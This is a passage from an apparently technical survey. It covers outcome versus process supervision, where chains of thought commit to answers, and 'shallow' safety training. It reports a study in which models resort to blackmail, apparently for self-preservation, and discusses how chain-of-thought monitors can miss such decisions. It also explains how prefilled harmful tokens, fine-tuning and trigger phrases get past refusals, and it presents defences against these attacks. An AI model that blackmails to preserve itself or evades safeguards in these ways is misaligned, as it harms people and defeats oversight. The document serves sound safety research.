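Here $n$ is the number of attempts, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of scoring rules considered, and $\lesssim$ means at most, up to a constant factor. Doubling the length of the chain requires about eight times as much data to reach the same error.

The coverage ratio $C$ measures how well the recorded attempts cover what $\pi$ does. It is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state to how often the recorded attempts do. If $\pi$ always takes an action that appears in 1% of the attempts, $C$ is at least 100.

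An overestimate at one step could cancel an underestimate at another, which would prevent totals from identifying the step scores. The proof rules out most such cancellation by using states that several routes share. Suppose the learned scores overrate one route into a state by 0.3 and underrate everything after it by 0.3, so the total is right. The same continuations also follow other routes into that state, and those totals would then be wrong. The argument works only if the future depends on the state and not on the route that led there.

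Jia and colleagues also consider the case where a developer can rerun the model from any step. They prove that rewarding a step's advantage, which is the change it makes to the model's success rate, favours the best strategy. Rewarding the success rate after the step, which Math-Shepherd's automated labels estimate, can favour the wrong one.

Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time from opening A, whatever it does next. From opening B it succeeds only 10% of the time, because it usually chooses the wrong second step. The right second step would always succeed. Adding the success rates after each step gives 1.8 for A and 1.1 for B, even when B is followed by the right step. Adding the changes in success rate instead gives $0.9-v$ for A and $1-v$ for B, where $v$ is the success rate before the opening, and this correctly ranks B higher. An entry-point supervisor who scores openings by the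 model's present success rate, as Sun and colleagues did, would also reject B until the model's choice of second step improved.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, measure the price of using totals more precisely. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best strategy, a learner with only totals needs on the order of $T^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts when coverage is good. An earlier result puts the minimum for step rewards at $T^3/\varepsilon^2$. The extra factor of $T$ remains even when the learner already knows what every action leads to, so it is purely the cost of compressing many scores into one number. For 100 steps, that could mean 100 times as much data. (These powers are higher than in the bound from Jia and colleagues because Ren and Xie let the total reward grow with the number of steps.)

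Learners that collect their own data by trial and error face a similar choice. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give a method that learns from results alone in polynomially many attempts if a single set of data could cover whatever the possible strategies might do. But they also construct a two-step problem in which learning from results alone requires exponentially many attempts, while learning from step rewards doesn't. The difficulty comes from the number of features that determine the reward, so even a short chain can be hard to learn from results alone.

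### When every step has to succeed

The guarantees for totals depend on rewards being added together. This often doesn't suit a long calculation or formal proof, because one uncorrected mistake makes the whole thing worthless.

Ren and Xie show what this does to learning with an example that amounts to guessing a password. At each of $T$ steps, the learner chooses 0 or 1, and the result is a success only if every choice matches a hidden sequence. The recorded attempts consist of random choices. Each digit appears in half of them at every position, so the coverage ratio is only 2. Yet nearly all the attempts fail, and a failure reveals only that one particular sequence was wrong. The expected shortfall from perfect success is at least

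$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big(1 - n\,2^{\,1-T}\big)$$

Bringing it below one eighth takes more than $2^{T-2}$ attempts, which is about 262,000 for 20 digits and 275 billion for 40. With feedback on each digit, a single attempt would reveal the whole password. If the lock reported only how many of 20 digits were right, someone could change one digit at a time and finish within 21 tries.

*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) finds the same barrier when a model trains on its own attempts. In its simplified setting, the model starts with an even chance of getting each step right and learns only from fully correct attempts. For a chain of $T$ steps, the first success takes $2^T$ attempts on average, which is over a million for 20 steps. If a process reward model can identify and reward the correct steps at the start of an attempt, the number of attempts needed grows only slightly faster than $T$.

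A supervisor with step labels still has to decide what to reward. The additive objective is the expected number of correct steps, and the stricter one is the probability that all of them are correct. If each step is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, these are

$$J_{\text{add}} = Tp, \qquad J_{\text{all}} = p^T$$

At 99% accuracy per step, a model gets 99 of 100 steps right on average but gets the whole chain right only 37% of the time. A model trained on the additive objective can therefore look nearly perfect while most of its chains contain a mistake.

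Training directly on the stricter objective, $J_{\text{all}}$, is difficult while the model is weak, because a small improvement in $p$ changes it by only $p^{T-1}$ times as much as it changes the additive objective, $J_{\text{add}}$. For 100 steps at 95% accuracy, that factor is about 0.006. Emadi suggests starting with the additive objective and gradually giving more weight to the stricter one as the model improves.

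Neither objective properly credits recovery. The stricter one rejects a solution in which the model makes a mistake, notices it and corrects it, while the additive one deducts a step. The two-state chain with a 9% chance of returning ends on course 90% of the time, but would score only 37% on the stricter objective. The 90% figure is the relevant one for most mathematics problems, but the 37% figure is relevant when actions are irreversible.

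### How the theorems fit together

The theorems differ in what the result records and in what the learner has to find out.

| Work | What the result records | What the learner has to find | Data needed as steps increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Sum of step rewards | A nearly best strategy | Polynomial |
| Ren and Xie | Sum of step rewards | A nearly best strategy | One factor of $T$ more than with step rewards |
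| Ren and Xie | Whether every step succeeded | A nearly best strategy | Exponential |
| Emadi | Success or failure | Whether one early step was good | Exponential |

The password example shows how most of the results in the table are consistent. If the state includes all the digits entered so far, the total reward is a sum of per-step rewards, with 0 for every step except the last, which earns 1 for the right password. The theorem from Jia and colleagues therefore applies, but the coverage ratio rises from 2 to $2^T$, because only one random attempt in $2^T$ contains the whole password. The exponential dependence on $T$ appears either in the objective or in the coverage ratio, depending on how one describes the problem.

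Emadi explains the disagreement with Jia and colleagues similarly, arguing that the coverage ratio grows exponentially in long processes. This is true if errors are permanent. If a chain has a 1% chance of going off course at each step and can't return, only about one chain in 23,000 is still on course after 1,000 steps, so the data contain very few examples of good work late in a chain.

It isn't true of a chain that can return to course. With a 9% chance of returning, about 90% of chains are on course at any late step and the rest are off it, however long the chain. Both states remain well covered, but the signal from the start still fades quickly. The theorems differ here because Jia and colleagues' learner can ignore a step whose effect is smaller than the permitted error, while Emadi's learner must judge it.

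### Whether language models meet the assumptions

Jia and colleagues' proof requires different routes to meet in the same state. This never happens in raw text, because the state is everything written so far, so texts with different openings can never reach the same state. They acknowledge this when they discuss direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. They note that at the token level, the coverage ratio essentially becomes the ratio for whole trajectories, which can be exponentially large. When it is that large, their guarantee is weak.

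One remedy, which Emadi uses, is to treat texts with the same meaning as the same state, such as "Therefore x = 5" and "Thus we conclude x equals 5". This requires each possible next state to be equally likely after either wording. Language models often violate this condition. In the experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues, two similar first sentences about identity theft had opposite results, with one leading to almost certain compliance and the other to certain refusal.

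Emadi allows for small violations and describes their effect as typically negligible, but the formula suggests otherwise. If wording shifts the probabilities by just 0.001 per step, the final success rates after 50 steps could differ by a further 10 percentage points. With the semiconductor figures, that shift lowers the guaranteed minimum number of results from thousands to about eight. The theorem would then no longer prove that results are uninformative about early steps, though they might still be.

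The exponential estimates are doubtful for a different reason. The password example assumes random guessing, and *Save the Good Prefix* assumes an even chance of success at each step, but a pretrained model usually does much better. If each of $T$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, getting them all right takes $(1/p)^T$ attempts on average. For 100 steps, that is about $10^{30}$ attempts at 50% accuracy and fewer than three at 99%. DeepSeek-AI's model could already solve some competition problems before reinforcement learning, so it had successes to learn from. Problems that a model almost never solves would still take a very large number of attempts.

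Outcome training can also teach a model about steps indirectly. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that reason before giving a verdict on a solution. It proves that the reasoning must contain information about individual steps if three conditions hold: the model can't already tell the verdict before reasoning, its verdicts are usually right, and the correctness of the steps largely determines the right verdict. The last condition is the least likely to hold outside mathematics. The judges that Wang and colleagues trained on verdicts alone could choose the better response while giving poor reasons.

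Emadi's experiments provide little direct evidence about language models. The tests of signal decay and checkpoint spacing used artificial chains with a contraction rate fixed in advance, so they mainly confirm the calculations. Two other tests used reasoning on grade-school mathematics problems:

- In one, a model made up to 16 attempts at each problem. The results had a correlation of about 0.49, and 16 attempts were worth only about 2.2 independent ones. But attempts that a model samples separately from the same prompt are independent once the prompt is fixed. The correlation probably reflects differences in difficulty between problems, which makes it a reason to train on more problems and not a limit on what repeated attempts reveal about one of them.
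- The other examined 50 chains of thought and found eight with a wrong answer although an automated check rated at least 80% of their steps correct. In six of the eight, it had approved every step. The check covered only the arithmetic, so it missed mistakes in setting up the problem or stating the answer. These cases say as much about a weak checker as about the additive objective.

Emadi also calculates a critical horizon of about 32 steps for a reasoning model with a million results. The calculation uses invented probabilities of moving between sound reasoning, minor errors and fatal errors, and Emadi leaves estimating contraction rates from data to future work. A developer could begin estimating them by cutting real chains of thought at several points, sampling many continuations from each, and measuring how quickly the success rates after good and bad openings converge. Sun and colleagues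 ran a partial version of this experiment, and the lock-in they found suggests that much of the start's influence lasted through the rest of the chain on their problems.

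## Where in the reasoning a model makes its decision

Researchers find where a model makes a decision by cutting its chain of thought after successive sentences and comparing what follows each cut. In resampling, the model generates the rest of the reasoning many times from each cut, and the researchers record how the runs end. In forced answering, the researchers end the reasoning at the cut, add a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record the model's immediate answer. Liao and colleagues forced an answer only after the first step. Forcing one after every sentence shows where the answer stops changing, which is the model's commitment point.

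Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compared the two methods on ten competition problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 144 sentences, and collected 100 forced answers and 100 new continuations at each sentence. With resampling, they measured a sentence's importance as

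$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A \mid S_i)\,\big]$$

where $A$ is the final answer, $S_i$ is the original sentence, and $T_i$ is the sentence that the model writes in its place. The sign $\not\approx$ means that the two differ in meaning. A replacement that only rewords the original reveals nothing about its influence, so the formula leaves such cases out.

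Suppose an early plan leads the model to do a calculation 50 sentences later, and the calculation gives the answer. If the model is forced to answer before it has done the calculation, it answers wrongly, so the plan seems to contribute nothing. Resampling shows the plan's effect, because a different plan would have led to different calculations. Consistent with this, sentences with calculations had the largest effect on forced answers, while plans and expressions of doubt, including decisions to backtrack, had the largest effect on resampled ones. A late commitment point therefore doesn't prove that the outcome was undecided until then.

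Resampling is the better test of influence, but it takes a lot of compute. A solution of 144 sentences needs 14,400 continuations, or roughly 30 million tokens at the lengths in this experiment.

Resampling a sentence can also miss its influence if the model writes the same thing again a few lines later. To prevent this, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) resampled repeatedly until the content no longer came back. The paper studied a scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. Statements about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the model's decision. Plans for the blackmail had more effect, so a monitor that looked for a selfish motive would have focused on sentences with little influence on the decision.

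### Where models decide to refuse

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether the chain of thought affects refusals. They collected 1,946 harmful or borderline requests from five public benchmarks and had four open models each write five chains of thought per request and five responses per chain. For the comparison below, they added 500 borderline requests because some of the models refused most of the original ones. Another model scored each response for compliance, from 0 to 1, without seeing the reasoning.

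If the chain of thought determines the outcome, responses that share a chain should agree, while responses from different chains may not. For example, if a request has two chains and every response scores 0 after one and 1 after the other, the standard deviation is 0.5 across all responses but 0 within each chain. The table gives both standard deviations, averaged over all requests.

| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation, all responses to a request | Standard deviation, responses to one chain |
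|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this reduction would appear even if the reasoning had no effect, because small groups tend to vary less. If one response out of 25 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the overall standard deviation is 0.20, but the average standard deviation within chains is only 0.08. This could explain much of the drop in the first three models, but not the fifteenfold drop in GPT-OSS-20B, whose response was almost certain once its reasoning was complete. The two DeepSeek models still gave varying responses after the same complete reasoning, so a supervisor who read all of it could not always have predicted the response.

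Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for where in the chain the decision falls, using requests whose scores varied widely overall (a standard deviation of at least 0.43) but hardly at all among responses from the same chain (at most 0.03). Chance is unlikely to explain this pattern, because if refusal and compliance were equally likely, five independent responses would all agree only one time in 16, and the selected requests required almost perfect agreement for every chain. The researchers sampled 32 such requests for each of two models and regenerated the reasoning ten times from the end of each sentence.

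In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome often settled at the first sentence, while in GPT-OSS-20B it settled gradually over the whole chain of reasoning. The researchers chose requests where the reasoning drove the outcome, so the experiment doesn't show how common either pattern is across all requests.

As with the identity-theft request, first sentences that led to opposite outcomes could be nearly identical. For a request to build a hoax website, the DeepSeek model's average score was 0.60 when its reasoning began with "I need to" and restated the task. When "the user is asking me to" came before the same restatement, the model refused in all 15 runs. A second model trained on the same teacher's outputs scored 1.00 with the first opening and 0.00 with the second. Openings that attributed the request to someone else usually led to refusal, while openings that presented it as the model's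 own task more often led to compliance. But the pattern is not reliable enough for a supervisor to use as a rule. For another request, two openings that presented the task as the model's own scored 0.98 and 0.48, and the main difference was whether the wording was about how "someone might go about" the act or simply how to do it.

The contrast between the two models may come from their training. The DeepSeek model is distilled, which means it learned to imitate a larger model's written reasoning, and Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that it may have picked up the form of deliberation without its full function. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning and taught it to reason about safety rules. But the models also differ in size (8 and 20 billion parameters), so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The contrast is still a reason for caution about the many safety experiments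 that use small distilled models, since they may exaggerate how much the opening matters.

### When answers to problems settle

On mathematics, logic and science problems, the answer often settles well before the reasoning ends. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence in the reasoning of three open models. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its preferred answer after sentence $i$, they define the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest rise:

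$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model usually settled on its final answer within a single sentence. This point came after 43% to 68% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark. In Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, it often came after only 13% to 23%. The models often went on to hedge and recheck their work, but the forced answer stayed nearly the same. Scalena and colleagues call this later text epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without influencing it.

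To test this, they changed numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to AIME problems and made the model answer again. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. At 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%.

The comparison is biased toward their conclusion, because the runs with changes after the boundary still contained all the correct earlier working. Even so, heavy changes to the text after the boundary, which supposedly has no effect, altered more than a quarter of the answers. Errors in that text may therefore do harm even if the text is unnecessary when correct.

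Stopping the model at the boundary also reduced accuracy somewhat. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect from a model's activations when it had settled on an answer, and ended the reasoning when the probe fired. On one set of mathematics problems, stopping at the first signal kept 89% of the accuracy of full reasoning, and waiting for five signals in a row kept 98%. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. Either the probe sometimes fired too early or some answers still depended on the remaining text.

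The difficulty of the question also affects when a model decides. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. It compared forced answers and probes with a monitor, a second language model used to check whether the reasoning so far had reached an answer. On MMLU-Redux, a broad test that mostly requires recall, the probes could identify the final answer almost from the start, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

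They call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were not. They measure this by the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rise as the reasoning unfolds, so a score near 0 means that both improve at about the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.435 and 0.227, respectively.

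Boppana and colleagues found that models commit earliest on easy problems, whereas Scalena and colleagues found that the model family affected the point of commitment more than the difficulty of the task did. The two findings may be compatible, because Scalena's team excluded every problem that the model could solve without reasoning, which removed those easy cases.

DeepSeek-R1 can change its answer even after a probe predicts that answer with high confidence. When it was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, its reasoning first pointed to an answer based on Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions and corrected its answer, and the probe's prediction changed with it. On a history question, by contrast, the model went through all four options three times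 without changing its initial answer.

Expressions of doubt in a trace are a partial clue to which case it is. The probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout 215 of 522 traces. In those traces, the model reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation in 2.0% of its steps, compared with 4.5% in the others.

### Reasoning written after the decision

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this lag between the decision and the text in nine open models on seven benchmarks. At each step, they estimated from the activations whether the model had settled on the correct answer, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the internal signal had stopped changing while the model kept writing.

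Cutting the reasoning off at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step, and replacing the steps' text with other text made almost no difference. So most of these steps probably contributed little to the answer. Three language models that judged the mismatches from the text alone rarely identified them as reasoning that continued after the answer was settled.

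Agreement varied widely around the 61.9% average. It was 91.4% for one model on a set of logic problems and 4.4% for another on a planning task. The measure also tracks only the correct answer, so a model that settles early on a wrong answer counts as undecided, even though these early wrong answers are the ones a supervisor most needs to find.

Li and colleagues warn that process reward models may reward fluent text written after a model has made its decision, rather than the reasoning that led to the decision. A step can earn a high score for being true, clear and relevant even if it had no effect on the answer.

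Some influences on an answer act gradually, with no single moment of decision. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong option. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a chain of thought that never mentioned it. They then moved progressively longer pieces of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue. The share of runs that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had the hint. Because the bias builds up over many plausible steps, a supervisor might approve the opening, or even every step, and still miss it.

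### Commitment in agents

An agent makes a series of decisions and may reason before each one. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B move through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted the reasoning behind each of 1,276 moves at up to 80 points and made the model choose up, down, left or right. They defined the commitment point as the earliest point after which the preferred move never changed.

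The model committed to a move at a median of 49% of the way through its reasoning, after switching its preferred move six times on average. It committed later when it reasoned for longer, at a median of 60% of the way through the longest quarter of traces and 32% through the shortest quarter. In 753 cases where the text contained a clear final choice, the forced choice had almost always settled before that choice appeared in the text, by a median of 523 tokens.

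High confidence in a move was a good but imperfect sign that the model had settled on it. Even when the model gave more than 90% probability to the move it would eventually make, there was an 8.9% chance that it would switch away at least once more before returning to it. This figure covers only moves that the model eventually made, so it doesn't measure how often the model strongly favoured a move and then abandoned it for good.

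The model switched from a best available move to an inferior one 161 times. In 66 of those cases, it still answered six questions about its surroundings correctly. Checking that an agent understands its situation therefore does not ensure that it acts on that understanding.

Okcu and colleagues also inserted a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, then forced the model to choose immediately. Where the second choice differed from the eventual move, the model always switched to the second choice if it had given the eventual move less than 70% probability. If it had given the eventual move 95% or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases. Macar and colleagues found much weaker effects when they inserted handwritten sentences into reasoning about blackmail, and larger ones when the model had written the sentence itself in that context. The results may differ because Macar and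 colleagues resampled the reasoning after the insertion, which gave the model room to ignore or correct the inserted sentence. A supervisor who inserts a correction should therefore check where the reasoning ends up and not just the model's next answer.

Each of these commitment points is for a single move. The agent saw the whole grid at every turn but had no record of its earlier moves, so the experiment doesn't show when an agent commits to a plan for an entire task.

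### A wrong answer that reasoning seldom repaired

A model can settle on a wrong answer early and keep it through much further reasoning. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The correct answer is "drive", since the car must be there. Across five system prompts, the model recommended walking in 85% to 100% of sampled runs. Over all 210 runs, it said "walk" 194 times and "drive" 10 times, and gave no clear recommendation in the other 6.

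Extended thinking helped only slightly. Nine of the ten correct answers came from runs with thinking switched on, but the error rate in those runs was 85% to 100%, depending on the prompt. In one wrong run, the model considered walking speed, weather and effort, briefly raised the question of where the car was parked, and moved on. Stating in the prompt that the car was in the user's driveway didn't solve the problem.

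Thinking had seemed to help much more in Jo's first results, with error rates as low as 45%, but most of the apparent benefit disappeared when Jo raised the token limit from 1,024 to 4,096. The lower limit had cut off many runs before they reached an answer.

These error rates show that the wrong answer is persistent, but not that it came first. To study the timing, Jo used a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For activations just before the recommendation appeared, its answer was "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended in "walk" and in 5 of 6 that ended in "drive". On unrelated text, it answered "walk" only 17% of the time. This is consistent with "walk" being the default and long reasoning occasionally overturning it, but the samples are tiny, and the answers depended heavily on how Jo worded the question about the activations. The experiment also covers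 only one small model and one test question, so the persistence of this error may not be typical.

### Errors inserted early, midway and late

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether damaging a model's reasoning changed its answer. They took problems that the model had solved correctly, altered one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Their main experiment used Gemma-2-9B-IT, a model with 9 billion parameters, and produced 21,238 continuations.

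Early errors led to a wrong answer more often than later ones, partly because more steps remained to build on them. Errors a quarter of the way through led to a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases, compared with 27.4% halfway through and 22.5% three-quarters of the way through. When nine or more steps were left, 41.0% of errors led to a wrong answer, compared with 19.7% when only one or two were left.

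Task difficulty made a larger difference. Inserted errors led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Changing numbers in the working rarely led to wrong answers on the grade-school problems but did so 64.5% of the time on harder arithmetic. On easy problems, the model usually reached the right answer regardless of the altered step, much as the larger models Boppana and colleagues studied settled on easy answers almost at once.

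Jia and Mu report that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains. That figure compares difficulty with the type of error and leaves out position, so the ranges above are better for comparing difficulty with position. The gap is 11 percentage points between the earliest and latest positions and 37 between the easiest and hardest tasks.

These figures may somewhat overstate the gap between tasks. When two people checked a random sample, they attributed fewer wrong answers on the hard tasks to the inserted errors than the automatic labels did (24% versus 44%), though the order of the tasks stayed the same. Training also affects how often a model follows inserted errors. A distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters did so much less often, in 16.8% of cases on the hard tasks.

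Jia and Mu made their earliest changes a quarter of the way through the reasoning, so they did not test the opening. They also inserted errors that the model would be unlikely to make on its own. Their results apply most directly to agents that take in wrong information from a tool or document partway through a task.

### Supervising before and after commitment

When a model decides late, a supervisor can't judge the decision from the opening. If GPT-OSS-20B settles gradually on how to answer a request, its first sentence leaves both refusal and compliance possible. The opening can still matter, because an early plan can make one answer likely long before the model is able to state it. Sun and colleagues found large differences in success after only 15% of the output. To learn whether better openings would help, a developer has to change the opening and resample the rest.

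When a model decides early, the case for intervening early is stronger, because a settled preference is harder to change. But an early decision isn't evidence of a correct one, as the car-wash question illustrates. The supervisor needs an independent way to judge the answer and has to apply it before the model starts defending that answer.

A model may also reverse a correct early decision. Researchers identify a commitment point by looking back over a finished trace, but a supervisor watching the reasoning unfold sees only the model's current preference. That preference can change even at 90% confidence, and the model sometimes abandons a refusal only at the end of its reasoning. A monitor that stops reading once the model seems confident does less work but misses these reversals.

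Text that no longer affects the answer can still matter, for example when reasoning that will end in a refusal explains a dangerous method in detail. Scalena and colleagues also point out that forced answers don't rule out other uses for the later text, such as supporting the next turn of a conversation. Their experiments, like nearly all experiments on commitment, used open models and problems with a single short answer, whereas a long agent task may have no single answer to commit to.

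## Safety training that reaches only the first words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) coined the term "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mainly teaches a chat model how to begin its answer. The model reliably refuses harmful requests in ordinary tests, but if something makes its answer begin differently, it continues much as it would have before safety training.

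### What safety training changes

Qi and colleagues compared versions of two open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, with and without safety training. They used HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The safety-trained Llama began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

They then gave the same instructions to the versions without safety training, but supplied the first words of a refusal and let the models write the rest. The table shows how often the answers were harmful.

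| Start of the answer | Llama-2-7B without safety training | Gemma-7B without safety training |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A model without safety training was almost as safe as a safety-trained one when its answers were made to begin with a few words of refusal. Refusals are common in ordinary text, so a model learns during pretraining how they continue. Safety training can therefore work by making the first words of a refusal more likely, without changing anything else.

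To find out whether it does, they took a harmful answer to each instruction and fed it token by token to the trained and untrained versions. At each position $k$, they measured how far the two models' predictions differed:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k}) \,\|\, p_{\text{untrained}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the instruction and $h_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before token $k$. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model predicted the next words much as the untrained model did.

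Safety training that reaches only the first words of an answer can fail when someone else supplies those words, which anyone who runs an open model can do. The safety-trained Llama produced harmful output 42.1% of the time when given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

### Why training stops so early

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is the product of two factors, one for its first token and one for the rest:

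$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Qi and colleagues consider the extreme case in which training lowers the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is 0, so the model never gives the harmful answer on its own. But if the answer's first token appears for any other reason, the model is certain to produce the rest. In a less extreme case, the first factor falls from 0.5 to 0.001 and the second stays at 0.9. The probability of the whole answer then falls from 0.45 to 0.0009, but the model is just as likely as before to continue the answer once it has started.

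Ordinary training does little to lower the second factor. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates refusals written by people, who don't naturally write half a harmful answer before refusing. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own output. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, add that the usual KL penalty favors changes to the first few tokens, because these make the model much safer while adding little to the penalty.

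Training also changes early tokens more than later ones, according to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026). When a model trains on a token to which it already gives probability $p$, the push on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$. If a model gives "I cannot" only a 5% chance after a harmful request, the push is strong. Once the refusal has begun, the model may give the next words a 99% chance, which leaves the push on them close to zero. Lyu and colleagues prove that training changes later predictions very little when the model is already this close to certain of them.

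Real refusals are less predictable than the proof assumes. In two Llama models without safety training, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. The proof's conclusion therefore holds only approximately. Much of the remaining uncertainty is probably about which of several equivalent phrasings comes next, and learning to predict the phrasing would do little for safety.

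*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead argues that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive training signals from many positions, while the signal from later tokens is diluted. The paper presents this as a limit of training word by word, whatever the method. The first remedy that Qi and colleagues tried kept the usual training objective and changed only the examples, so its success fits the account from Lyu and colleagues better.

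### Training a model to recover

That remedy is recovery training. Each example combines a harmful instruction $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$ that breaks off the answer. Training maximises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The first term makes a refusal more likely even after $k$ tokens of a harmful answer. The second makes the model keep its original answers $y'$ to harmless instructions $x'$, so that it stays useful. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2. Half the time $k$ was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise $k$ was a random number from 1 to 100.

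Qi and colleagues applied this to the safety-trained Llama with only 256 harmful instructions. Its divergence from the untrained model rose at later positions, and it became harder to misuse in several ways. The table shows the share of harmful answers on HEx-PHI.

| Test | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens replaced | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens replaced | 57.0% | 4.5% |
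| Prompts optimised by computer to defeat refusals | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Worst answer over many sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model was slightly less useful after recovery training. A judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before.

Other training methods also reach beyond the opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model in stages and measures how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer becomes. Between positions 20 and 100, the average drop in log-probability was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for its baseline. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models and reports a divergence that stays high throughout the reasoning and answer on safety data but stays low on general data. Neither measurement shows how the models behave after a bad opening, which has to be tested separately.

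### Protecting the first five tokens

The second remedy applies when customers fine-tune a safety-trained model on their own data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens.

They therefore designed a training objective that resists change at those positions. It multiplies the usual update for the token at position $t$ by a weight:

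$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the original safety-trained model. The constant $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the training objective resists change at that position. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so $\rho_t$ and the weight are both 1. As fine-tuning makes a token more likely, the weight falls and the updates shrink.

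$\beta_t$ is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four, and 0.1 for the rest. If a token has become ten times as likely as before, its weight is about 0.02 at positions two to five but 0.89 later on. The model can therefore learn new content almost freely but hardly change how its answers begin.

| Data used for fine-tuning Llama | Harmful answers, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful answers, first five tokens protected |
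|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Examples of absolute obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Harmful examples tied to a secret trigger phrase | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Summaries of harmless dialogues | 23.4% | 3.2% |

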